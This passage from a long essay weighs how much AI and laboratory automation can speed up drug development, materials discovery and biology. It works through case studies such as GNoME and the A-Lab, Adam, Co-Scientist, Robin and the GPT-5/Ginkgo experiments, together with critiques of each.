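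If drug development takes ten years in total, using AI to cut the first part to one year would shorten it to five to six years, making it 1.7 to 2 times as fast. Eliminating the first part entirely would make development 2 to 2.5 times as fast, the maximum under Amdahl's law. These estimates are generous. If development takes 12 years, cutting the first part to one year makes it only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. If a well-run company already finds its candidate in three years, the same cut shortens a ten-year process to eight years, making it 1.25 times as fast.

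Rentosertib's timetable also suggests that trials and review take longer than the work before them. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives 30 months from the start of a project to the first tests in people. Xu estimates that the last trial and the regulator's review will take 36 to 48 months, not counting Phases 1 and 2.

Saving four or five years on a drug that works would matter a great deal to people with a fatal disease. It would do less to reduce the cost of research, because failures account for most of the cost of each approved drug, and candidates found faster can still fail.

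### Fewer failures and shorter trials

Defenders of automating science stage by stage can reply that AI will choose better drug candidates as well as choosing them faster. If AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, trials with the same hospitals and patients could yield twice as many successful drugs, though no single drug would reach patients sooner.

Better candidates could also shorten trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of the benefit, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, other things being equal. This supports Amodei's claim that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work.

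Trials must also be large enough to detect rare side effects. If 300 people take a drug, a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 5%. Even a highly effective drug may therefore need a large trial, especially if healthy people or patients with mild disease will take it for years.

Scannell doubts that AI will improve the odds much in the near term. An algorithm needs training data that resemble the problem, and for diseases that lack good treatments, those data come from the same poor disease models that have failed to identify good drugs. Even a more capable AI would lack the necessary information about patients. Human genetics is one source of that information, as the recovery since 2010 suggests.

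In rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, each patient takes the drug or a placebo for one year. The other two or three years before approval are for enrolling 320 people, waiting for the last of them to finish, analysing the data and completing regulatory review. Most of that additional time comes from organisation and rules, so more hospitals, faster enrolment or a quicker review could shorten it.

The year of treatment is closer to a biological limit, since it takes time to tell whether a drug has further slowed a disease that already progresses slowly. This limit varies a lot between diseases. Zasocitinib's advantage over Sotyktu was visible after eight weeks, because psoriasis clears quickly when a drug works and doctors can see the improvement on the skin.

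Faster trials would help most if discovery were also faster. In the ten-year example, suppose that everything after the candidate is found takes four to five years and that reforms halve it. The reforms alone would make development about 1.3 times as fast. With a one-year discovery stage as well, the total would fall to between 3 and 3.5 years, roughly three times as fast. This gain doesn't require automating trials, so it would owe more to reorganising human work than to automating one stage after another.

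Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes that rentosertib lowered several blood markers of scarring within the 12 weeks of the Phase 2a trial. If regulators had accepted these changes as proof of benefit, Phase 3 could have been much shorter. But a surrogate is another predictive test, with the same weakness as the others. If it correlates poorly with survival, the faster trial gives the wrong answer, and this time the error harms the patients who take the drug.

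Simulated patients are similarly limited, because simulations are based on data from people who have already had a treatment, and nobody had taken a drug that blocks TNIK before rentosertib. Insilico uses software to predict the results of its trials, but it still has to run them.

Simulating only the placebo group looks more practical, because there are many records of patients who received standard care. In a trial with two equal groups, it could nearly halve the number of people to recruit. But the simulation would have to be accurate. The two figures for rentosertib's placebo group differ by 42 ml, more than a third of the drug's apparent benefit, and an error that large in a simulated group could make a mediocre drug look good.

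### How fast biomedical research could go

Hebenstreit and colleagues ask the same question about biomedical research in general. They divide a project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publication, and call only one of them, running the experiment, physical. They then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Some examples:

| Task | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|
| Professional writing | 1.7 |
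| Writing code | 2.2 |
| Analysing measurements of individual cells | 2–4 |
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article from the literature | 75–300 |
| Making 20 compounds with a robot | 1.7 |
| Isolating bacterial colonies | more than 20 |
| Running chemistry experiments, 16 at a time | about 40 |

The figures measure different things. The last row compares a robot that did 688 experiments in eight days with a person who does them one at a time, taking half a day over each. The laboratory gets results about 40 times as fast, even if each reaction takes just as long.

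From the lower figures, Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of work. From the higher ones, they take 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work as what future systems might reach. They apply both to an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are a fixed wait for biology:

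total time = (compressible time / speed-up) + fixed time

| Speed-up of cognitive work | Physical work unchanged | Physical work ×2 | Physical work ×25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 months | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| ×2 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| ×100 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Today's AI would make the project about 1.8 times as fast, and the most advanced version would make it ten times as fast. The three fixed months would then take up 83% of the remaining time. The tenfold speedup depends on the fixed wait being short. If a project of the same length included a year of treatment that nobody could shorten, AI could make it at most three times as fast.

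The formula also understates the time spent waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, so both become 100 times faster in the advanced scenario. Yet they cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a round. Ethics approvals average between 50 and 138 days. An AI that reads a manuscript in a minute saves the six hours, but the rest of the delay goes away only if journals and committees change how they work.

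Eight senior biomedical researchers rated the advanced estimates against projects they had led, which had taken 72 months on average. All seven who rated experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight also thought the estimates for generating hypotheses and for running experiments were too high. They had fewer doubts about paperwork. Four of seven called the estimate for ethics approval plausible, and four of eight said the same about preparing manuscripts.

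One researcher objected that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another objected that a study of effects three months after treatment takes three months. Only the second limit is fixed, because using more clinics could speed up blood collection.

All eight people said the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools was at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Most considered the need for people to set the direction of research a minor or insignificant limit, although DeBardeleben lists choosing what deserves attention as one of the things that will become scarce. Eight people are too few to settle that disagreement, and their doubts about hypotheses and experiment design are forecasts about systems none of them had used.

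## Predicted materials and the laboratory built to make them

Materials chemistry looks like a better field than medicine for one automated stage to lead to the next, because chemists can heat a few powders together and have an X-ray pattern of the product within days, instead of waiting for results from patients. The best-known test came in November 2023, when GNoME and the A-Lab were announced on the same day. GNoME is a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals, and the A-Lab is a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots try to make predicted compounds.

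### How a computer decides that a crystal is stable

GNoME combines a fast neural network with density functional theory (DFT), a slower but more accurate way of calculating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. In each round, programs generate candidate crystals, for instance by swapping elements in known ones, and the network discards those whose predicted energy is too high. DFT then calculates the energy of the rest, and these results become training data for the next round. Because DFT is a calculation, the loop doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments.

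A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds, made from the same atoms in the same proportions, has a lower energy. The lowest energies form a boundary called the convex hull. A crystal 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above the hull could lower its energy by splitting into other compounds.

Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing compounds the database contains. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals and called 380,000 of them stable. All 2.2 million were stable when compared with the compounds already in the databases, but most were not once they were also compared with one another. Compounds that nobody has thought of yet could rule out more.

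The calculation also describes a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists often make these compounds at around 1,000 °C. Suppose a crystal contains equal numbers of two similar metal atoms. DFT works with whole atoms in a small repeating unit, so it has to give each metal its own sites. In a furnace the metals can swap sites, and heat favours a random arrangement. Stability above absolute zero depends on free energy, which even mixing lowers by up to kT ln 2 per mixed site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV. If two atoms in every five mix, the free energy falls by about 30 meV per atom, enough to outweigh a 10 meV advantage for the ordered crystal.

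GNoME's list contains compounds of this kind, such as TbSmSeO₂. Terbium and samarium have the same charge and nearly the same size, yet the prediction gives them separate sites. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, consider such ordering highly unlikely in practice. They picked ten of the 384,870 entries in GNoME's stable set at random and matched each to a known structure, usually one with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, but low-symmetry structures are far more common across the whole set than among crystals that people have made, which also suggests artificial ordering.

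About 42,000 of the entries, or 11%, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful, though they thought the method promising. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper.

### Robots that mix, heat and measure

Researchers were predicting materials faster than they could make them well before GNoME. Two of the main public databases of calculated crystals, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, date from about 2013. *High Throughput Synthesis As an Enabling Capability for Materials and Interface Discovery* (Gregoire, 2019) called synthesis a primary bottleneck in energy materials. Nanowerk's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* presents the A-Lab as a response to the hundreds of thousands of predictions waiting for slow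 tests. In this account, the A-Lab is an example of unlocking by demand, because the backlog of predictions created the need for a faster lab.

The A-Lab also uses predictions in its experiments. It plans reactions with calculated energies, and uses calculated structures to work out what X-ray pattern a compound should give if nobody has measured it. GNoME played a small part, since the team took its targets from the October 2022 edition of the Materials Project and used DeepMind's data only to cross-check them.

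The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, meaning that software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a closed loop, in which each result helps choose the next experiment:

1. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with similar materials. Another model proposes a temperature.
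2. Machines weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dry the mixture in a crucible.
3. A robot arm loads the crucibles into furnaces, up to eight in each, and the furnaces hold them at the chosen temperature for four hours.
4. Another arm has the product ground to powder and carries it to an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.
5. A neural network estimates which compounds the sample contains and in what amounts, and a second program checks the estimate against the scan.
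6. If the target makes up half of the sample or less, an algorithm proposes new powders or a different temperature, and the loop starts again.

People still chose the targets, filled the powder bottles, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with equipment faults.

The team originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected figures are 36 from 57. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, and recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 successful targets. The learning algorithm improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had not formed at first. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route that avoided two intermediate compounds that leave little energy to drive the final step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

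Even at this speed, the A-Lab would need about 310 years to try each of GNoME's 380,000 crystals once. More laboratories would help, and researchers don't need to try every crystal, but choosing which ones to try then becomes important.

### What the X-ray patterns showed

When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, they scatter into a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. To identify a compound, researchers use Rietveld refinement, in which they calculate the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjust the details until it matches the measured pattern as closely as possible. A close match doesn't prove the structure is right, because a different structure, or a mixture of known compounds, may match just as well.

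Chemists at Princeton and University College London went through the A-Lab's patterns compound by compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 that the team had listed as full successes, and many had more than one:

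| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to identify the compound | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most serious problem was disorder, in which different metals share the same sites in a crystal. The Materials Project predicted a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, with the two metals on separate sites. That order should produce extra peaks in the X-ray diffraction pattern, including one near 21.1°, but the A-Lab's pattern doesn't have them. The sample was probably magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mixed in one crystal, a material chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were ordered versions of known compounds related to the pigment Naples yellow. In some of these,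 X-rays could hardly have revealed the predicted order, because tin and antimony differ by a single electron and scatter X-rays almost identically.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. But showing that a material is new requires ruling out the known alternatives, and the A-Lab paper hadn't done that.

### What the correction changed

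The correction appeared in 2026, more than two years after the 17-day run. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 by hand and called four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis.

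The correction and the critique conflict less than they appear to, because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different compound, and usually a known one. A reader can accept that the A-Lab made 36 of its targets under the looser definition and still conclude that it discovered no new materials.

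The robots and much of the recipe software worked, but the automated analysis failed. It could usually identify the main ingredient of a sample, which is enough to tell whether one recipe works better than another, but a claim of discovery requires ruling out every plausible known compound. People were also partly responsible, because they chose the test for novelty and sometimes substituted a disordered structure by hand when the predicted one fitted badly.

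An error at this stage also affects later experiments. The A-Lab stops working on a target once the software identifies more than half of the sample as that material, so a false identification can end the search. The software also records the reactions it infers took place and uses them to plan later recipes. A closed loop can therefore repeat an error before anyone finds it.

### Whether a predicted compound will form

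A later test shows how much the choice of candidates matters. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, a cheap and fast method, and identified the products by X-ray.

| What formed | Targets |
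|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Some other disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something they couldn't identify | 4 |

Three of the eight compounds in the first two rows turned out to be known already. The experiment produced three new compounds by the strictest standard, which counts only ordered compounds with compositions nobody had reported. A gentler method might have produced compounds that arc melting did not.

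The stability calculations were part of the problem. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. But the failures also followed a pattern. Eleven targets passed three filters: a low estimated chance of disorder, an energy below the hull in one of the databases, and a structure that a simulation predicted would not distort spontaneously. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers identified the filters partly from these same results, so the filters still need to be tested on new compounds.

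Other groups have had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of the 16 new compounds it attempted, all within a single, well-understood family, and another that attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. As in drug discovery, choosing candidates better can help more than having more of them. Smit and Garcia (2026) similarly argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI has to be combined with chemical insight because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

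### From a compound to a useful material

Cheetham and Seshadri point out that chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has a use. GNoME's public entries list a crystal's composition, atomic positions and energy. An engineer can't tell directly from these whether a battery made with the crystal would last.

Researchers use calculations to screen databases for useful properties, but each prediction depends on the one before it being right. Three of the 34 compounds in the arc-melting test were chosen partly because a calculation predicted they would be superconductors. Only one formed, and chemists already knew of it. Even when a compound forms, properties calculated for the ordered crystal may not apply if its atoms are disordered.

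Measuring a compound's properties requires a purer sample than detecting the compound does. The A-Lab counted a target as made when it was the largest part of the sample, and many of its samples contained prominent by-products. An impurity can conduct electricity or react with air when the target doesn't, so someone has to find a recipe that gives a purer sample before the measurements are of much use. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, enough for early tests in devices, but Szymanski and colleagues leave device performance to future versions of the laboratory.

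Manufacturing adds constraints that the stability calculation doesn't include. In two of the three new compounds from the arc-melting test, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, five of every seven atoms are platinum, which is so expensive that the compounds would have to be extraordinarily useful to justify making them by the tonne. A factory must also make the same product every time from raw materials less pure than a laboratory's, and a process that works in a crucible may heat a larger batch unevenly.

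Cheetham and Seshadri concluded from earlier work on lithium-ion batteries and high-temperature superconductors that most breakthroughs came from exploring compounds that were already known. If so, robots that measure the properties of known compounds might do more for technology than robots that make new ones.

### Materials laboratories in late 2026

According to the review *From prediction to realization*, AI has identified millions of structures as stable, but researchers have so far made only several hundred of them. Some of this gap doesn't matter, because many of the predictions aren't worth testing.

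Self-driving laboratories have done best where the goal is a number that an instrument can measure. Before the A-Lab, such systems had improved the yield of carbon nanotubes, the performance of solar cells and the activity of light-driven catalysts. Identifying an unknown powder is harder because the instrument produces a pattern that people or software must interpret.

The A-Lab now also produces data for planning syntheses. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes experiments in which the lab reacts powders two at a time to help predict the temperature at which a reaction begins. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the lab's 17 failures in 2023, so better predictions could improve the next recipes. This would be unlocking by supply, with automated experiments providing the data for automated test design. This less dramatic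 use of the robots may prove more valuable than discovering dozens of compounds in 17 days.

Analysis is improving too. *Dara* (2025) presents software that evaluates several explanations for an X-ray pattern instead of only the expected one. For the arc-melting test, Di Gianluca and colleagues built an automated search that included a disordered version of every ordered structure, which addresses the main criticism of the A-Lab. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, helped write the analysis code, searched the literature and ran refinements when instructed. This is a modest case of unlocking by transfer, because a general-purpose model did part of the work at the stage where the A-Lab's specialised software had failed. The researchers still checked its output and made every final choice of structure.

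Better software can't recover information that the measurement didn't capture. In two of the arc-melted compounds, iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that the peaks revealing their order would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends confirming results with a second, independent kind of measurement, and reporting attempted syntheses separately from confirmed compounds. The second measurement requires another instrument and often adds a delay to a loop whose appeal was its speed.

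### A study that nobody should cite

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that for six months seemed to provide direct evidence that an AI tool had sped up materials discovery at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool found 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. It also claimed that scientists spent less time thinking up candidates and more time evaluating them.

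In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). In the same statement, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

The paper provides no evidence for the claim about evaluation, which had seemed to be a measurement of what happens to one stage of research when AI speeds up the stage before it. The claim is still plausible, since cheap yarn drew people into weaving before anyone had a good power loom.

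## Automated laboratories and AI-generated hypotheses in biology

Biologists had a robot that tested its own software's hypotheses 14 years before the A-Lab. Adam, built at Aberystwyth University in Wales, began work on baker's yeast at the end of 2005. It did the whole cycle from hypothesis to result, but hardly anyone built another like it for many years.

### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Biologists often know that a cell contains a certain enzyme without knowing which gene encodes it, and Adam's task was to find such genes. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe its closed loop:

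1. Software goes through a model of yeast metabolism and lists the enzymes that have no known gene.
2. It looks up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searches yeast DNA for similar sequences. Each match is a hypothesis.
3. It works out which nutrients should change the growth of a yeast strain that lacks the gene, if the hypothesis is right.
4. Robot arms and liquid handlers mix strains and nutrients, incubate them, and measure how cloudy the liquid becomes as the yeast grows.
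5. Statistical software compares the growth curves, and the results update the model.

The second step needed gene sequences from many organisms, so automated sequencing supplied part of what the hypothesis stage required.

Adam's software produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and Adam's experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses. Biologists confirmed three of those 12 by hand and found evidence for another six in the literature. The only evidence for the remaining three came from Adam's experiments.

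Adam also got one gene's function wrong. Its growth tests indicated that the gene encoded an enzyme called glutaminase, but the gene was already known to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. The gene may do both. The model of metabolism didn't include this kind of regulation, so the software couldn't generate that explanation. More experiments of the same sort wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

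Ross King, who led the project, says in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026) that his group's first paper, in 2004, showed only that the stages could be automated one at a time. His group took another five years to report a full cycle that found something new. After that, he says, "not much happened" for many years. He blames cautious British research funding after the financial crisis and a lack of interest elsewhere, which lasted until AI became fashionable around 2017.

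Cost was another obstacle. Sparkes and colleagues admitted that their robots weren't yet as cost-effective as human scientists. The method was also probably too narrow to spread easily, because few organisms offer all three things Adam needed: a detailed model of metabolism, a library of strains that each lacked one gene, and questions it could answer from growth curves.

### The Chalmers system and its 1,933 hypotheses

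King now works partly at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where his group has built a successor that includes an LLM. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system studies the effect of nutrients on yeast under chemical stress. The growth experiments run on Eve, a robot that King's group first switched on in 2009.

The hypotheses come from a logic program and a statistical model, not from the LLM. The logic program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical model links those patterns to measured levels of amino acids. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that yeast with less of the amino acid arginine resists caffeine better. The LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), then writes several plans for testing a hypothesis, picks one and turns it into a file that other software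 converts into instructions for the robots.

Adam's builders had to write special code to design experiments. Brunnsåker and colleagues say hand-written rules could have replaced the LLM at some steps, but would have taken time and expert effort to develop. This is unlocking by transfer, because a general-purpose model did much of the test design.

The group tested eight hypotheses in the laboratory, about 0.4% of what the software had generated, and checked a ninth against data it already had. The eight came out as follows:

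| Effect on the yeast's resistance | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| In the predicted direction | 3 |
| In the opposite direction | 3 |
| No clear effect | 2 |

Each hypothesis also implied that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells. Both predictions were correct only for the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine. Eight tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but these results don't suggest that most of the other 1,925 hypotheses are right. Several of the failures still revealed real interactions that nobody had studied much.

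One of the three successes came from feedback, in a closed loop that ran only once. After a prediction about formic acid failed, software searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for a better explanation and picked out a compound called aminoadipate. Adding aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid.

The robots didn't need to test the ninth hypothesis because stored data already contradicted it. The data came from yeast that the group had grown with the relevant amino acid and formic acid, as a control for another test.

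Seventeen years after Adam's results, the same research group still needed people to prepare stock solutions and reference samples, move some plates between machines, carry files between computers that weren't on the same network, and review each plan for safety. None of this is intellectually difficult, and Brunnsåker and colleagues think better robots and laboratory layouts could remove most of it.

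### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

LLMs have had more effect on the hypothesis stage, where the work is largely reading. Co-Scientist, the Google system that Peltz used to search for liver drugs, runs several LLM agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and revise the best ones.

The best-known test of Co-Scientist came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade studying certain pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria, sometimes carrying antibiotic resistance. They found that this DNA travels in a virus-like shell and takes its tail from viruses that infect bacteria. Different tails fit different hosts, so the DNA can enter new species. In 2024, before the team published this finding, Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem. According to Google DeepMind, the system returned five ranked hypotheses within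 two days, and the top one matched his team's answer.

The dispute is about how much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the team published a paper on how the same DNA takes tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had access to it. New Scientist reported that the researchers believed at the time that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a sceptical blog post, says the 2023 paper contained a version of the hypothesis and criticises the BBC for leaving this out of its coverage.

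Both accounts can be right. Co-Scientist didn't need to see the unpublished result, but it had to combine published findings in a way the team had missed for years. That ability is useful if Amodei is right that many discoveries could have come sooner. But combining findings this way is much easier when someone has already picked the question and knows it has an interesting answer. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that his team set a question it had already explored so that it could judge the response.

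The test doesn't show that Co-Scientist could have replaced the decade of work. If the team had known the right hypothesis in 2014, they would still have had to prove it in the laboratory. Co-Scientist also drew on some papers that didn't exist then.

Peltz's liver test, in which Co-Scientist's drug choices did better than his own, was fairer in one respect, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. ArnoldIT relays an objection that researchers had already studied the drugs Co-Scientist chose as treatments for liver fibrosis. If so, the system found promising leads in the literature rather than inventing a new use for the drugs. The difference matters for forecasts, because a system that mainly recovers neglected leads may run out of good ones.

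In a third test, Co-Scientist suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, including some already backed by laboratory evidence and others that nobody had proposed for the disease. Some of these drugs worked against leukaemia cells in dishes. Nature Asia, summarising the paper published in Nature in May 2026, notes that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical tests.

None of these tests automated the experiment, but Co-Scientist has created some demand for more experiments. Google DeepMind has opened a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce. The first response to a surplus of hypotheses has included paying people to do more of the next stage by hand, as happened in early cotton weaving.

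### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, covers more of the process. It reads the literature, proposes drugs and experiments, analyses the results and suggests what to do next, but people carry out the experiments.

FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells at the back of the eye gets worse at clearing away debris, and Robin proposed helping the cells do this. It suggested drugs called ROCK inhibitors, one of which, ripasudil, is already used to treat glaucoma in Japan. In an update to its announcement, FutureHouse (2025) says further tests in cells taken from human eyes supported Robin's approach. It also says Robin proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and that nobody had suggested for the disease before.

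Some of those claims have been checked more than others. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's data analysis, and the paper passed peer review at Nature. The claims of novelty are FutureHouse's own, qualified with "to our knowledge". When some readers said the ROCK inhibitor idea was obvious in retrospect, Andrew White of FutureHouse told The Scientist that this was great because it meant people believed it. Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps patients with this disease.

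Kosmos, a later system from FutureHouse's spin-out Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a goal and works for up to 12 hours, reading papers and writing analysis code. Its developers reported in November 2025 that independent scientists had judged about 79% of a sample of its statements accurate. The figure was about 86% for data analysis and 82% for claims from the literature, but only 58% for statements that interpreted and combined findings. New hypotheses usually depend on these interpretive statements. If a conclusion needs three of them and their errors are independent, it will be right about 20% of the time.

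The developers also said that collaborators estimated one long run was equivalent to about six months of their own work. The estimate comes from people who were working with the company and doesn't subtract the time needed to find the wrong statements.

Zitnik (2026) reviews this kind of work in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* and concludes that the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back is "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine. The review points out that each test there is slow, costly and only partly informative. Robin's results are anecdotal, since they came from one disease and a few rounds of experiments.

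### A language model that chose 36,000 reactions

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger closed loop. They connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments ordered through software. The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing DNA with machinery extracted from cells, without having to keep the cells alive.

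GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, software rejected plans that the robots couldn't execute, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The companies reported that producing a protein cost 40% less than with the best previous method, and that the reagents cost 57% less. People still handled reagents and improved the laboratory protocols.

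This is stronger evidence than the Chalmers work that an LLM can direct experiments at scale. But the problem was unusually suitable, because the mixtures can be tested without waiting for cells to divide and the target was a single number, the cost of a fluorescent protein whose glow makes it easy to measure. The result may not carry over to other proteins. King's distinction in the Robohub interview also applies here. He says that most automated systems optimise something rather than test hypotheses, which is useful but not necessarily science.

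The cost figures also don't show how much GPT-5 contributed. Robots that test 36,000 mixtures might find a good one even if a simpler program chose the mixtures. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, cite a 2025 study in which researchers tested whether LLM agents learn from their results by shuffling the results before the agents saw them. The agents' choices of experiment didn't change. Those agents may have been weaker than GPT-5, but running the same test on GPT-5, or comparing it with a standard optimisation program, would show how much of the saving came from the model.

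### Protocols that nobody runs twice

Andrew Carroll, who works in genomics, recalls that one day in the first year of his PhD he cycled to a supermarket, bought a coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water. He was trying to watch plant cells rebuild their walls, and fresh coconut water contains substances that help the cells recover. Nobody had identified all of them, and processed coconut water didn't work.

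Carroll uses this to illustrate the long tail of laboratory work, the many procedures that researchers need but rarely repeat. Robots suit procedures that run thousands of times, because someone has to set up and test the equipment for each new procedure. If that takes 200 hours and saves two hours of work per run, it saves time overall only after 100 runs, which is far fewer than a sequencing centre does but far more than most students will ever need. Carroll says that if robots had done all of his gene cloning, he would have spent the extra time at the microscope.

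Scientists also know a lot that they have never written down, such as how to get a difficult cell line to grow. Google DeepMind says that LLMs lack this tacit knowledge, but that scientists can now pass some of it on in "skills", text files that tell an agent how to perform a task. Skills work for knowledge a scientist can put into words, but they help less with noticing that something looks wrong. Sparkes and colleagues found that people were better than their robots at spotting faulty plastic dishes and misplaced plates. Similarly, Rodriques's laboratory needed someone to notice an oily film.

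Animal work requires manual skill and long waits. A technician has to hold a struggling mouse, inject it and judge whether it is ill, and no two mice behave quite the same way. Breeding also takes time. To combine mutations in two genes, a laboratory usually crosses two strains and then breeds their offspring with each other. If the genes are on different chromosomes, only one in 16 of the second generation will have two copies of each mutation. Mice gestate for about three weeks and take six to eight more to mature, so even with faster robots, these animals would reach adulthood about five months after the first mating.

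Automation is expensive even for work that suits robots, because laboratories must pay for servicing and training as well as the machines. Sharing equipment spreads the cost over more experiments, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of automated facilities. But researchers still have to do the work by hand if a shared facility doesn't offer their protocol.

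### More experiments, but no shorter ones

Robots have greatly increased the number of experiments a laboratory can run at once, but they have done much less to shorten each one. The robot Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical one took four days because the yeast had to grow. At full capacity, Adam could therefore have about 4,000 experiments in progress.

Adding robots saves time when experiments can run in parallel. A laboratory with 10,000 separate compounds to screen, for example, can nearly halve the time by adding a second robot. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the robot Adam could fit only about 91 into a year, and adding more robots wouldn't raise that number.

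In the Chalmers system, each culture grows for 20 hours. Testing all 1,933 hypotheses one after another would take about 4.4 years of growing time, while testing ten at once would cut this to a little over five months. But the aminoadipate experiment couldn't start until the formic acid experiment had finished, so extra robots wouldn't have made that discovery happen sooner.

The OpenAI and Ginkgo project ran a huge number of experiments but in only six rounds, so GPT-5 had just five chances to use its results to choose the next experiments. That was enough to improve a recipe, but a biologist working out why a treatment fails may need a long series of small experiments, each based on the results of the one before.

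A laboratory can reduce these delays by learning more from each round of experiments. Hur and Lee propose an agent that uses published knowledge to avoid uninformative experiments, and that replaces a slow measurement with a quick, cheap one when the quick one can reliably predict the slow one's result. They haven't yet tested the full system. The cheap measurement may also predict the real outcome poorly, a risk that Scannell and Bosley found in drug discovery.

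Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for cells to grow, for example by using cell-free protein synthesis. But they still have to wait when studying how living cells grow, age or respond to months of treatment.

### When AI lowers the cost of automating a protocol

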